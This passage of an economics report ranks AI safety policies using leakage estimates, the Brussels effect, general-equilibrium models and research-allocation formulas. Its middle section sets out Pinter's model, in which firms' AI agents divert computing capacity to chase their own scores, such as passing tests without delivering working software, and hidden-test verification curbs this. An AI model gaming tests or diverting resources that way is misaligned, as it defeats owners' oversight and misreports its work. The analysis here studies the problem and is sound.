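Many people claim that one country's taxes or regulations shift AI work to other countries. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest rates and move computing abroad. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that American companies produced 40 large AI models in one year, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, and claims that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will widen the gap. But the count does not show how many models Europe would have produced without the Act, and Europe's developers could lag for other reasons, such as a lack of capital.

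Companies have also withheld a model from a market or threatened to leave it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta's decision not to release an advanced AI model in the EU, which the company blamed on regulatory uncertainty. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, but it stayed. Neither case shows leakage. The absence of Meta's model moved no harm abroad if Europeans did without it, though leakage could be large if they switched to something less safe.

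*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a stronger case, based on evasion. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make bans harder to enforce because people can run the smaller ones on their own computers, where no provider can monitor their use.

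This is good evidence that people get around restrictions, but it doesn't give a leakage rate. If the export controls kept $1.6 billion of chips out of restricted countries in those eight months, the smuggling network offset 10 per cent of the effect. If they kept out $16 billion, it offset 1 per cent. The other evidence has similar gaps:

| Evidence | What it measures | What a leakage rate would also need |
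|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | $160 million of chips in one network | Chips that the controls kept out, and other networks |
| Survey on banned tools | Organisations with known or suspected use | Use that the bans prevented, and harm from each tool |
| Meta's decision | One model that Europeans could not use | What Europeans used instead |
| Count of large AI models | Models produced in each region | Models each region would have produced without the Act |

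Better data may come from Virginia, where lawmakers have approved a tax that Faivre and Cen say appears to be the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A researcher could compare data centre growth in Virginia with growth in similar states before and after the tax. If growth slowed in Virginia, the researcher could check whether it sped up more in neighbouring states than in distant ones. This would measure how much computing moved, but a funder would still need to estimate the harm per unit of computing in each place.

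Leakage may be smaller than companies' warnings suggest. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU when they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output (*Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). Moving a data centre from Paris to Dubai therefore doesn't free a company from the Act if it keeps selling to Europeans. An electricity tax is easier to avoid by moving because it doesn't apply to electricity used abroad.

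Governments may also keep some control over computing that has already moved abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that the operator's nationality often matters as well as the location. The US government could regulate computing abroad through the American companies that run it. This also limits other countries' control over data centres on their own soil, which may be subject to a foreign government's rules.

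Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that rules don't repel business at all, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment flows towards regulated markets. He also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. For a ranking, the review is more useful evidence than the flow of investment. Rich countries tend to have both strict rules and plenty of investment, so the flow doesn't show that rules attract investment.

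Gomes suggests that a government restricting access to powerful AI could reduce leakage by also offering subsidised access through monitored data centres, which would give more people a reason to stay within the rules. The funder should compare the restriction alone with the combined policy, including the cost of the subsidy.

### Do strict rules spread?

A local rule can reduce harm abroad if companies apply it everywhere or other governments copy it. When this happens with EU law, people call it the Brussels effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

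Whether a company follows an EU rule in other markets depends on the cost of keeping two versions. Suppose a rule requires extra safety training that would make an AI model $20 million a year more expensive to run outside the EU. If a separate model for other markets would cost $50 million a year, the company will use the safer one everywhere. If the rule only requires documents that cost $5 million for each market, the company will write them only for the EU.

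Experts disagree about which case is closer to the AI Act, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Christoph (2026) argues that compliance is mostly documentation, so a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide because making a different model for each market would be expensive. Both arguments could be right about different parts of the law, so a funder could expect a rule on how companies train AI models to spread further than a rule on what they disclose.

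Most of the evidence suggests that few governments will copy the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, found that Peru had passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the Act as influential in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but also reports critics' concern that European rules may not suit countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers a looser kind of influence, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another.

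In the most detailed count, Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU. None of the 20 hosts a developer of the most advanced systems. By 30 July 2026, 16 of them had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating AI models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

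The count measures similarity rather than influence, so it may include governments that would have adopted their provisions without the EU's example. The lack of binding duties matters more for a ranking, because an analyst who assumed that 19 other jurisdictions would soon match the EU's requirements would greatly exaggerate the benefit of an EU rule.

Partial copying could be harmful. Most of the binding duties that Schwab and colleagues found apply to companies that use or sell AI applications, not to those that build the underlying models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. In this model, a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement. In one example with three fields, a requirement on the developer alone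 slightly improves safety in all of them. Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model, but the possibility that they could is a reason not to count every foreign rule as a benefit.

Weak rules can spread too. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes how the US government's move towards lighter oversight added to pressure on European leaders to pause the AI Act. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. European companies had also asked for a delay, so the timing doesn't prove that American policy caused it.

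Safety methods may spread more easily than laws because nobody has to pass legislation to use them. Their benefit abroad still depends on whether anyone there has the staff and authority to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost all the evaluation bodies in their sample without the power to act on results.

### Using leakage in a ranking

In the following example, three invented options have the same cost and the same effect on surplus. The computing tax prevents the most harm at home but drives some developers abroad. The safety rule applies to every service sold in the country, wherever the provider is based. Foreign regulators adopt the audit standard, so its leakage is negative.

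| Option (illustrative) | Harm prevented at home | Leakage | Harm prevented worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing tax | $3.0 billion | 40 per cent | $1.80 billion |
| Safety rule for services | $2.2 billion | 10 per cent | $1.98 billion |
| Audit standard | $1.5 billion | −50 per cent | $2.25 billion |

Counting effects worldwide reverses the order. The funder doesn't know these leakage rates precisely, but it can work out how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. The tax would overtake the audit standard if the tax's leakage were below 25 per cent. The audit standard would fall behind the safety rule if the harm it prevented abroad were less than 32 per cent of the harm it prevented at home, and it would come last if that share were below 20 per cent. Before choosing the standard, the funder should therefore ask foreign regulators whether they would use it and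 what they would need to enforce it.

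## Ranking with a general-equilibrium model

A safety rule might require people to review the work of AI agents. Firms could hire a few hundred reviewers at the going wage, but hiring 100,000 would draw workers from other jobs and raise wages throughout the economy. A general-equilibrium model includes this wage increase, which a multi-market model leaves out.

### Building and using the model

The analyst starts by choosing the sectors and the factors of production, which are basic inputs such as labour, capital and computing capacity. The options being ranked determine how much detail the model needs. To compare the review rule with a tax on AI chips, for example, the analyst must separate computing from other capital, because otherwise a tax on chips would look the same in the model as a tax on factories.

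The next step is to calibrate the model by setting its numbers so that it reproduces a real year's economy before any option is applied. Business accounts supply some of these numbers. If firms in a sector always spend 60 per cent of their costs on labour and 40 per cent on computing, the analyst can write output as a constant times labour^0.6 × computing^0.4. Other elasticities have to come from separate evidence or judgement, because one year's accounts don't show how firms respond when prices change.

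The analyst then applies the option as a shock, a change to one or more of these numbers. The review rule raises the labour needed for each unit of AI services. A tax puts a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, and the analyst must also decide how the government spends the revenue. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital, including computing and robots, reduces income inequality in the short run if the government pays out the revenue as a universal basic income. The reduction is smaller if the revenue subsidises labour, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI.

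A computer then solves for all the prices, as in a multi-market model, but people's spending must also match their incomes at those prices. Only relative prices matter, so the analyst fixes one price and measures the others against it. The analyst then converts the change in households' wellbeing into money, usually as the payment that would have made them as well off at the old prices as the option does. Any external harm the model omits still counts against the option, as in a single-market analysis.

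Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people each earn $60,000 a year and the review rule takes 100,000 of them from other jobs. If wages stay fixed, this costs $6 billion a year. If employers instead cut their workforce by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in wages, wages have to rise by about 0.67 per cent, or $400 a year, before other employers release enough people. The lost output elsewhere is then worth about $6.02 billion a year, so including the wage rise adds only $20 million to the cost. But the higher wages also move $12 billion a year from employers to workers, twice the cost of the rule.

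Higher wages also give firms a reason to replace staff with AI agents. If agents already cause $20 billion of external harm a year and firms use them 0.3 per cent more, harm rises by $60 million, three times the correction to the rule's cost. As with linked markets, the analyst should look first for price changes that affect harm or people the funder particularly wants to help.

### Large and small models

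Large computable models divide a real economy into many industries and solve for prices numerically. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations. People can do each task alone or with help from AI, or leave it to equipment and AI services. Real GDP rises by 29.8 per cent in the main simulation, but this depends heavily on how unevenly AI raises productivity across tasks. If very large gains are more common, the increase roughly doubles. The usual elasticities of substitution matter less, so an analyst has reason to spend more effort on estimating what AI can do in each task.

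Other models add trade. *AI meets trade* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers OECD members and the G20 economies. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly can still gain from cheaper imports, though they risk losing competitiveness. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) uses a World Trade Organization trade model to compare four scenarios for how far the less-prepared economies catch up.

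*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) combines estimates for 65 industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Uneven progress across industries could reduce this gain if spending shifts towards the industries that improve least. This effect is small when buyers can easily switch between industries' products or when labour and capital can move freely.

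These models all estimate the effects of AI's spread rather than the effects of a safety measure. A few others come closer to modelling policy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes a tax on income from robots and a levy on AI revenue, at illustrative rates of 15 and 10 per cent. *GATE* (2025) links AI development, automation and economic growth, and can include external effects of research. It solves for the investment path that an ideal planner would choose, so an analyst would have to adapt it to show how competing firms would respond to a tax.

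Nobody appears to have published a large computable model of an AI safety option. Faivre and Cen found a similar gap in research on AI taxes. That research focuses on raising revenue and sharing AI's gains, and has not systematically matched taxes to AI's different harms.

Small analytical models use a few equations instead. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), for example, has two sectors and three kinds of labour, one of which AI can replace directly. Five markets have to clear: one for the final product, one for AI output and one for each kind of labour. With so few equations, a reader can trace each result to the assumption behind it, but the model is too unrealistic for its numbers to serve as forecasts. A funder could use a small model to find out which effects might reverse a ranking, then a large one to estimate their size.

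### Reading welfare from one market

Sometimes an analyst can measure effects across the whole economy without solving a full model. An ordinary demand curve holds other prices fixed, while an equilibrium demand curve shows how much people buy at each price after the linked markets have adjusted. An equilibrium supply curve does the same for sellers. Thurman (1993), in *The Welfare Significance and Nonsignificance of General Equilibrium Demand and Supply Curves*, proves that an analyst can use these curves to measure the welfare effects in all the markets when linked markets feed back into the original one through only demand or only supply.

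Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the cost of each lesson from an AI tutor. Some pupils switch to human tutors, whose fees rise. After both markets settle, pupils take 90 million AI lessons a year instead of 100 million. If AI companies can supply any number of lessons at the same cost per lesson, the area behind the equilibrium demand curve is $1 × 95 million, or $95 million a year. This equals the pupils' loss minus the human tutors' gain.

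The shortcut can fail if AI companies also pay human tutors to write training material. Higher tutors' fees then increase both the demand for AI lessons and the cost of supplying them. Thurman shows that feedback through both demand and supply can make the equilibrium curves depend on the policy the analyst is trying to evaluate.

External harm is a different problem, and it arises even with a single channel. Suppose 8 million of the lost lessons move to an unregulated AI tutor that causes $2 of harm to outsiders per lesson. The rule then adds $16 million of harm in that market. The equilibrium curves omit this harm, as ordinary demand and supply curves do. They also show how many lessons the regulated market lost but not where those lessons went, so the analyst needs a model of the linked market to find the harm.

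### How prices affect AI diversion

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a case in which prices change the harm that each unit of computing causes. His small, one-sector model is a general-equilibrium model because wages and household incomes adjust. Each firm combines workers with computing capacity. Its AI agent puts an amount a of that capacity into useful work and diverts the rest, b. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

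The agent maximises:

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The share m is the part of profits that people expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a common loss. The second term is a score for something the owner doesn't value for its own sake, such as passing tests without delivering working software. A higher ψ gives this score more weight, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. If the agent diverts anything, it does so up to the point where:

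m × profit from one more useful unit = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Prices restrain diversion through the left-hand side. In several of Pinter's examples, 1 per cent more useful capacity raises output by 0.2 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by 0.4 per cent. If AI agents everywhere cut useful capacity by 10 per cent and wages stay the same, the profit from one more useful unit rises by 7.3 per cent because useful capacity is scarcer. But firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall by 2.1 per cent until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes useful computing more profitable, which brings the total rise in profit from one more useful unit to 8.8 per cent.

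Each firm in the model takes wages as given, so it would expect the 7.3 per cent. That figure is a partial-equilibrium result inside a general-equilibrium model, and it differs from the other figure because wages change.

The risk of a common loss rises with total diversion and weakens the restraint. Such a loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents and diversion more attractive. If the loss cut scores by the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear, but the risk of a common loss would remain.

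When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. Pinter gives an extreme example in which people keep only 1 per cent of their income after a common loss. The table adds output and the probability of loss, both calculated from his formulas.

| Possible outcome | Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Output before any loss (no diversion = 100) |
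|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3 per cent | 14 per cent | 99 |
| Middle | 35 per cent | 83 per cent | 92 |
| High diversion | 87 per cent | 99 per cent | 66 |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in how much diversion the agents expect would lead them away from it. The other two sustain themselves. If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their profits, which makes useful work worthwhile. If they expect a lot, they expect firms to lose most of their profits, so useful work isn't worthwhile.

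This makes the benefit of an option hard to estimate from small changes. In the example, ψ is 0.023. An option that lowered it to 0.018 would make zero diversion possible, but the economy could remain at high diversion. Only a value below about 0.0167 would rule out high diversion. Two options with almost the same effect on AI agents could therefore have very different benefits if only one lowers ψ below that value.

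### Why firms may install too much capacity

Before production starts, owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner anticipates how its own agent will behave but takes wages and common risk as given. Pinter compares this choice with a coordinated change by all firms and finds three gaps between the private and social returns:

- **Price gap.** When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful computing becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. The higher wages themselves are a transfer to workers, and the cost to society is the extra diversion.
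- **Incentive gap.** More diversion raises common risk, which gives every agent a further reason to divert. Output therefore grows by less than it would at unchanged risk.
- **Direct-risk gap.** More diversion makes it likelier that everyone loses income.

The price gap, the incentive gap and the direct risk term are all negative in the one-sector model, provided that agents divert some capacity and the feedback from common risk is not too strong. A small coordinated cut in capacity then raises welfare. In Pinter's example, another unit of capacity reduces household wellbeing by 0.200 and adds 0.141 in social benefit, for a net change of −0.059. Cutting capacity by 1 per cent is therefore worth about as much as 0.03 per cent more consumption. Putting his numbers into his formulas splits the −0.059 into −0.012 for the price gap, −0.003 for the incentive gap and −0.044 for direct risk.

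Welfare is highest when firms install 14 per cent less than they would choose themselves. Cutting further lowers welfare because the lost output outweighs the savings and the lower risk.

The price gap disappears if owners commit to a workforce before the AI agent allocates its capacity, but the two gaps from common risk remain and a small cut still helps. *The AI investment race* (2026), also from the Bank for International Settlements, finds overinvestment for a different reason. In its model, firms compete for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue.

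### Why a second sector changes the result

With two sectors, more AI capacity can raise welfare even though AI agents divert some of it. Pinter illustrates the two sectors with software and consumer devices, which combine to make a final product. Firms in both sectors use AI agents. In his numerical example, agents divert about 61 per cent of capacity in sector 1 (software) but only 0.25 per cent in sector 2 (devices).

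If device makers (sector 2) install more capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more profitable for software firms (sector 1), so their AI agents move some diverted capacity back into it. Each extra unit of capacity in sector 2 adds less than 0.003 units of diversion in that sector but removes about 0.023 units in sector 1, so total diversion falls by 0.021 units.

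Expanding sector 1, by contrast, raises total diversion by 0.634 units for each unit of capacity. Agents in sector 1 divert a large part of the new capacity, and the small improvement in sector 2 cannot offset this because agents there already divert almost nothing.

The table shows how each extra unit of capacity affects welfare at the investment level firms choose. Pinter reports the totals, and the separate gaps follow from his formulas.

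| Where capacity expands | Price gap | Incentive gap | Direct-risk gap | Total, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | −0.044 | −0.001 | −0.020 | −0.066 |
| Sector 2 | +0.010 | less than +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.011 |

The price gap is positive for sector 2 because device makers don't benefit from the useful work that their expansion encourages in software firms. This gap accounts for about 94 per cent of the gain. The case for more capacity in sector 2 therefore rests mainly on higher output and very little on lower common risk.

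### Comparing capacity charges

A capacity charge is a tax per unit of installed AI computing capacity. In Pinter's model, the government returns the revenue to households in equal lump sums. The charge doesn't enter the AI agent's objective, so it affects diversion only by changing how much capacity firms install. The table shows the effects per unit of a very small charge.

| Charge on | Capacity in sector 1 | Capacity in sector 2 | Total diversion | Welfare |
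|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Sector 2 | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both sectors | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

Each welfare effect is the sum, across sectors, of the change in capacity times the welfare effect of capacity in that sector. The charge on sector 1 reduces capacity there, which contributes −0.440 × −0.066 = +0.029, and the small expansion of sector 2 raises welfare slightly more. The charge on sector 2 lowers welfare because it shrinks the sector where capacity is useful and slightly expands the one where it is harmful. The charge on both sectors produces a large gain from less capacity in sector 1 and a smaller loss from less capacity in sector 2.

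The ranking stays the same when Pinter solves the model again for a charge equal to 10 per cent of the average cost of installing another unit. The effects are small. Charging sector 1 is equivalent to a 0.078 per cent rise in consumption, charging both sectors to a 0.047 per cent rise, and charging sector 2 to a 0.032 per cent fall. Charging both sectors lowers the probability of a common loss from about 2.07 to 2.00 per cent.

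A single-market analysis would rank the charges differently. At fixed prices, an extra unit of capacity in sector 2 adds about 0.002 units of diversion and slightly raises the risk to everyone, so a charge there looks mildly beneficial, and charging both sectors ranks just above charging sector 1 alone. When prices adjust so that all markets clear, charging sector 1 alone ranks first and the charge on sector 2 is harmful. Pinter doesn't make this comparison, but his parameters are enough to calculate it.

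A regulator may not know which sector resembles sector 1, and charging only the wrong one does harm. With the very small charge, targeting one sector has a higher expected benefit than charging both only if the regulator is at least 81 per cent sure it has chosen correctly. With the 10 per cent charge, the threshold is about 72 per cent.

### How robust the results are

Pinter solved the two-sector model again for 27 combinations of the weights that AI agents give to their scores in each sector. He varied the weight from half to twice its original value in sector 1 and from half to 128 times in sector 2. A small expansion of sector 2 raised welfare in 25 cases, and a small expansion of sector 1 lowered it in all 27. A small charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 cases.

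However, expanding sector 2 lowered total diversion in only 14 cases. In the other 11 cases where welfare rose, diversion also rose, but the extra output outweighed the extra risk. A funder who wanted only to prevent a common loss would reject the expansion in those 11 cases, while one who counted total welfare would support it.

The result is more sensitive to how quickly the reward for diversion falls in sector 2. In the original example, the first 0.0001 units of diversion halve the reward for diverting more, so agents there stop almost immediately. If halving the reward takes 0.01 units, the welfare gain from expanding sector 2 falls from 0.011 to 0.001. If it takes 0.03 units, expansion lowers welfare by 0.011. Without common risk, expansion would still raise welfare by 0.004, so the common risk changes the decision about whether to expand.

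Diversion may also be more dangerous in one sector than in the other. If a diverted unit in sector 1 is only a tenth as dangerous as one in sector 2, expanding sector 2 lowers total diversion but makes a common loss slightly more likely. The extra output still raises welfare. Pinter tried relative dangers from 0.05 to 10, and the ranking of the three charges never changed.

The case for expanding sector 2 also depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two goods that people use when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The threshold is:

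1 + 1/ℓ

where ℓ is the share of revenue that firms spend on labour. It is 3.5 in the example, where ℓ is 0.4. Below the threshold, expanding one sector draws some capacity back into useful work in the other, though not always enough to lower total diversion. At the threshold or above, the exception vanishes. Buyers switch to devices so easily that the price of software hardly rises, and higher wages remove any extra incentive for useful work. A small cut in capacity then raises welfare in any sector where agents divert, as it does in the one-sector model.

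Software and the devices that run it are probably below 3.5, since people use them together. Two rival chatbots could easily be above it, so a funder shouldn't use the two-sector example to argue for expanding one chatbot company to make a rival's agents safer.

### Verification or less capacity

Firms can also pay to check what their AI agents do. For example, hidden tests make it harder for a coding agent to earn credit for software that only looks correct. In Pinter's model, such verification reduces the weight the agent gives to its score.

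If all firms buy more verification but keep the same capacity, diversion falls and useful work increases, so firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful computing less profitable, which partly offsets the improvement. Owners didn't expect the wage increase when they decided how much to spend, so without common risk, firms would already be buying slightly too much verification. Common risk works in the other direction, because less diversion makes a loss less likely. The total effect can be positive or negative.

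In Pinter's numerical example, his formulas give −0.006 for the wage effect and +0.024 for the effects of lower risk, so more verification helps. If diversion were only about a quarter as dangerous, the two would roughly cancel.

Moving money from capacity to verification gives a clearer result. In the same example, cutting capacity by 0.0054 units pays for verification that reduces diversion by about 0.0055 units. Almost all the capacity that firms give up is capacity their agents would have diverted, so useful capacity doesn't fall and wages barely change. Common risk falls, and welfare rises by 0.037 per unit of verification, about twice the gain from verification alone. Pinter shows that this shift raises welfare from any starting point where owners have made their best private choice, agents divert some capacity and the feedback from common risk is not too strong. This holds even in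 a sector where more capacity would itself be beneficial.

A verification subsidy would not necessarily raise welfare. Firms might verify more without reducing their capacity, or even install more capacity because their agents have become more reliable. An analyst would have to model how firms respond to the subsidy before ranking it against a capacity charge.

### Limits of the model

Pinter chose most of these numbers to illustrate how the model works, rather than estimating them from data. He says that setting a different tax rate for each sector would require precise calibration. The signs are more useful than the sizes, though some of the signs also change with the assumptions.

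Most of the welfare results are local derivatives, which describe very small changes from the starting point, so they can't be scaled up to predict the effect of halving AI capacity. The 10 per cent charge is a partial check, but Pinter has not shown that the starting point is the only possible investment equilibrium. A large policy could also move the economy from high to low diversion, or from low to high.

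The common loss in the model destroys income but doesn't kill anyone. It also has to leave people some income, because the wellbeing formula gives an infinite loss at zero income. The model therefore can't value extinction, and an analyst would need to add deaths separately.

Total welfare also doesn't show who gains. In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of output falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by 5 per cent and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, but wages fall by 11 per cent. Workers who don't own shares in firms could be worse off even though total welfare rises.

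Each AI agent in the main model is too small to affect wages or common risk. In practice, many firms may rely on the same provider, so Pinter also considers a controller that directs agents at several firms at once. Diversion lowers those firms' wage bills, which encourages the controller to divert more, but it also puts all their profits at risk, which encourages the controller to divert less. Concentration can therefore raise or lower diversion.

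The model has no foreign countries, so a capacity charge can't drive computing abroad. About a third of the gain from reducing capacity in sector 1 comes from lower common risk. If that capacity moved abroad instead and its agents created the same danger for everyone, that part of the gain would disappear.

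## Ranking research fields by what other fields learn from them

A general-equilibrium model tracks purchases between industries but leaves out what they learn from one another. Suppose researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a system is about to give a false answer. Engineers who monitor AI products could use the finding to build better alarms. They would not pay for it, so the benefit would not appear in any market.

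Links like this are common. *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, traces the scientific articles behind US patents. It finds that 80 per cent of articles cited at least once by other scientists belong to a line of work that leads to a patent. These links also differ from the links between buyers and sellers. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) finds a correlation of only 0.32 between which US industries cite each other's patents and which buy each other's products.

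### How the model works

Liu and Ma calculate the best way to divide a fixed research budget among fields that learn from one another. In their model, a field's new results depend on how many researchers it has and on existing knowledge in every field:

new results in field i = researchers × productivity × q₁^ωᵢ₁ × q₂^ωᵢ₂ × …

Here q₁ is the stock of knowledge in field 1, and ωᵢ₁ is the percentage increase in field i's results when that stock grows by 1 per cent. The exponents for each field add up to 1. New results then add to the field's own knowledge:

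growth of knowledge = λ × ln(new results / existing knowledge)

The logarithm makes returns diminish. Doubling the number of researchers has the same immediate effect on a field's growth whether the field starts with ten or 1,000.

The best shares of the budget are:

γ′ ∝ β′(I − Ω/(1 + ρ/λ))⁻¹

- γ lists each field's share of the budget. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst divides each result by their total to get the shares.
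- β lists the direct weights, which measure how much people gain from each field's own products. The weights add up to 1, and the prime mark means that the list is written as a row.
- Ω is the table of exponents. Each row shows where one field gets its knowledge.
- I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- ρ is the yearly discount rate.
- λ sets how fast new results add to knowledge, and so how soon other fields benefit.

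The matrix inverse, written as the power −1, adds up the direct benefits, the benefits to fields that learn from the first results, the benefits to fields that learn from those fields, and so on. Each round's weight is 1/(1 + ρ/λ) times the previous round's. The formula is the same in Liu and Ma's July 2023 and June 2024 drafts.

### Interpretability and monitoring

In an illustrative case, a funder divides its money between interpretability and product monitoring. Interpretability researchers learn only from their own field, while monitoring researchers learn equally from both. Monitoring has a higher direct weight (0.8) than interpretability (0.2) because it protects people sooner.

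Interpretability accounts for 20 per cent of the direct benefit. In the first round of learning, it keeps that 20 per cent and gains half of monitoring's 80 per cent, for a total of 60 per cent. Its share rises to 80 per cent in the next round and 90 per cent in the one after. A patient funder, who counts each round 0.9 times as much as the last, gives these later rounds a lot of weight, while an impatient funder, who uses a factor of 0.3, mostly counts the direct benefit.

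| Funder (illustrative) | Weight of each round relative to the last | Interpretability | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, global | 0.9 | 85 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Liu and Ma's baseline values, global | 0.77 | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Impatient, global | 0.3 | 34 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Patient, national, with half of knowledge from abroad | 0.45 | 43 per cent | 57 per cent |

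Liu and Ma use a discount rate of 5 per cent. They set λ at 0.17 because they find that the effect of past patents on new ones halves in about four years. With that λ, the patient funder's discount rate is about 2 per cent and the impatient funder's is about 40 per cent. A funder might have a rate as high as 40 per cent if it combines a normal 5 per cent rate with a 30 per cent chance each year that a new kind of AI makes existing findings useless. Interpretability gets more than half of the money as long as the discount rate is below about 14 per cent.

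The last row of the table uses Liu and Ma's version for a country that also learns from abroad, which multiplies each entry in Ω by the share of that knowledge that comes from the country's own researchers. If the share is one half, extra research at home does half as much for later work at home, and each round of learning counts for 0.45 times as much as the one before, instead of 0.9 times. A national funder would therefore put monitoring first and a global funder would put interpretability first, even if both were equally patient. If every government left the basic work to others, the world would have too little of it.

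The ranking changes when about 61 per cent of a country's knowledge comes from within the country. American patents make about 70 per cent of their citations to other American patents, and at that share a patient funder would still put interpretability first, at 57 per cent. The domestic share is well below half in China, Germany and South Korea. Liu and Ma do not calculate the best allocation for a world of many countries, so the global figures treat the world as a single economy.

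### What the next dollar adds

A field's ideal share does not show where a small funder should put its next grant. Liu and Ma measure the welfare gain from moving to the ideal shares as:

ln(1 + gain) = (ψλ/ρ) × the sum over fields of γᵢ × ln(γᵢ/bᵢ)

The gain is a permanent percentage rise in consumption, bᵢ is field i's current share of research, and ψ measures how much productivity rises with knowledge. Under this formula, the value of an extra dollar in field i is proportional to γᵢ/bᵢ, the field's ideal share divided by its current share.

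Suppose interpretability should have about 85 per cent of the money but already has 90 per cent. The ratio of ideal to current share is 0.95 for interpretability and 1.45 for monitoring, so the next dollar does about 50 per cent more good in monitoring. To rank grants using the ideal shares, a funder needs to know how much everyone else is spending on each field.

A safety funder does not control spending on chips or medicine, but Liu and Ma show that if a planner can move money among only some fields, the best shares within that group stay in the same proportions as in the full solution. The funder can therefore compare safety fields with each other, provided that Ω also includes the other fields through which knowledge passes between them.

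The formula is unreliable for deciding whether to close a field. As a field's current share approaches zero, the gain from funding it properly grows without limit, because every field in the model is essential to some later research or product. A funder who thinks a research programme is a dead end should leave it out of the calculation. The model also does not determine how large the total budget should be.

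### Evidence from patents

Liu and Ma fill in Ω using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities. If 30 per cent of the citations in one technology class go to computing patents, they enter 0.3 for what that class learns from computing. Medical science, computing and basic electric elements, which include semiconductors, are the most central of the 131 classes. Maximising long-run growth would mean giving the top class about ten times as much research money as the class ranked 20th.

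An industry's patenting might rise after patenting in the industries it cites because it learns from them, or because a boom, in electronics for example, increases patenting in several related industries at once. If a common boom were the explanation, an industry's patenting should also follow earlier patenting in the industries that cite it. Liu and Ma find that it follows only the industries it cites. They also look at changes in patenting that come from research tax rules, which are unlikely to reflect a boom in the citing industry, and find an effect of about the same size. This is good evidence that knowledge flows along citations, at least for patented technology.

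The estimated gain from using the model has changed a lot between drafts. In 2021, Liu and Ma reported that the United States could raise welfare by more than 19.6 per cent if it allocated research as efficiently as Japan. The June 2024 draft gives a gain of 8.04 per cent for moving from the US allocation of 2010 to the ideal one. Reaching the ideal should raise welfare more than matching Japan's efficiency, because Japan's own allocation falls short of its ideal, so the lower figure reflects a change in the method or data. The abstract of *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* from a May 2025 conference also gives 8 per cent. Liu lists the paper as accepted by the *American Economic Review*.

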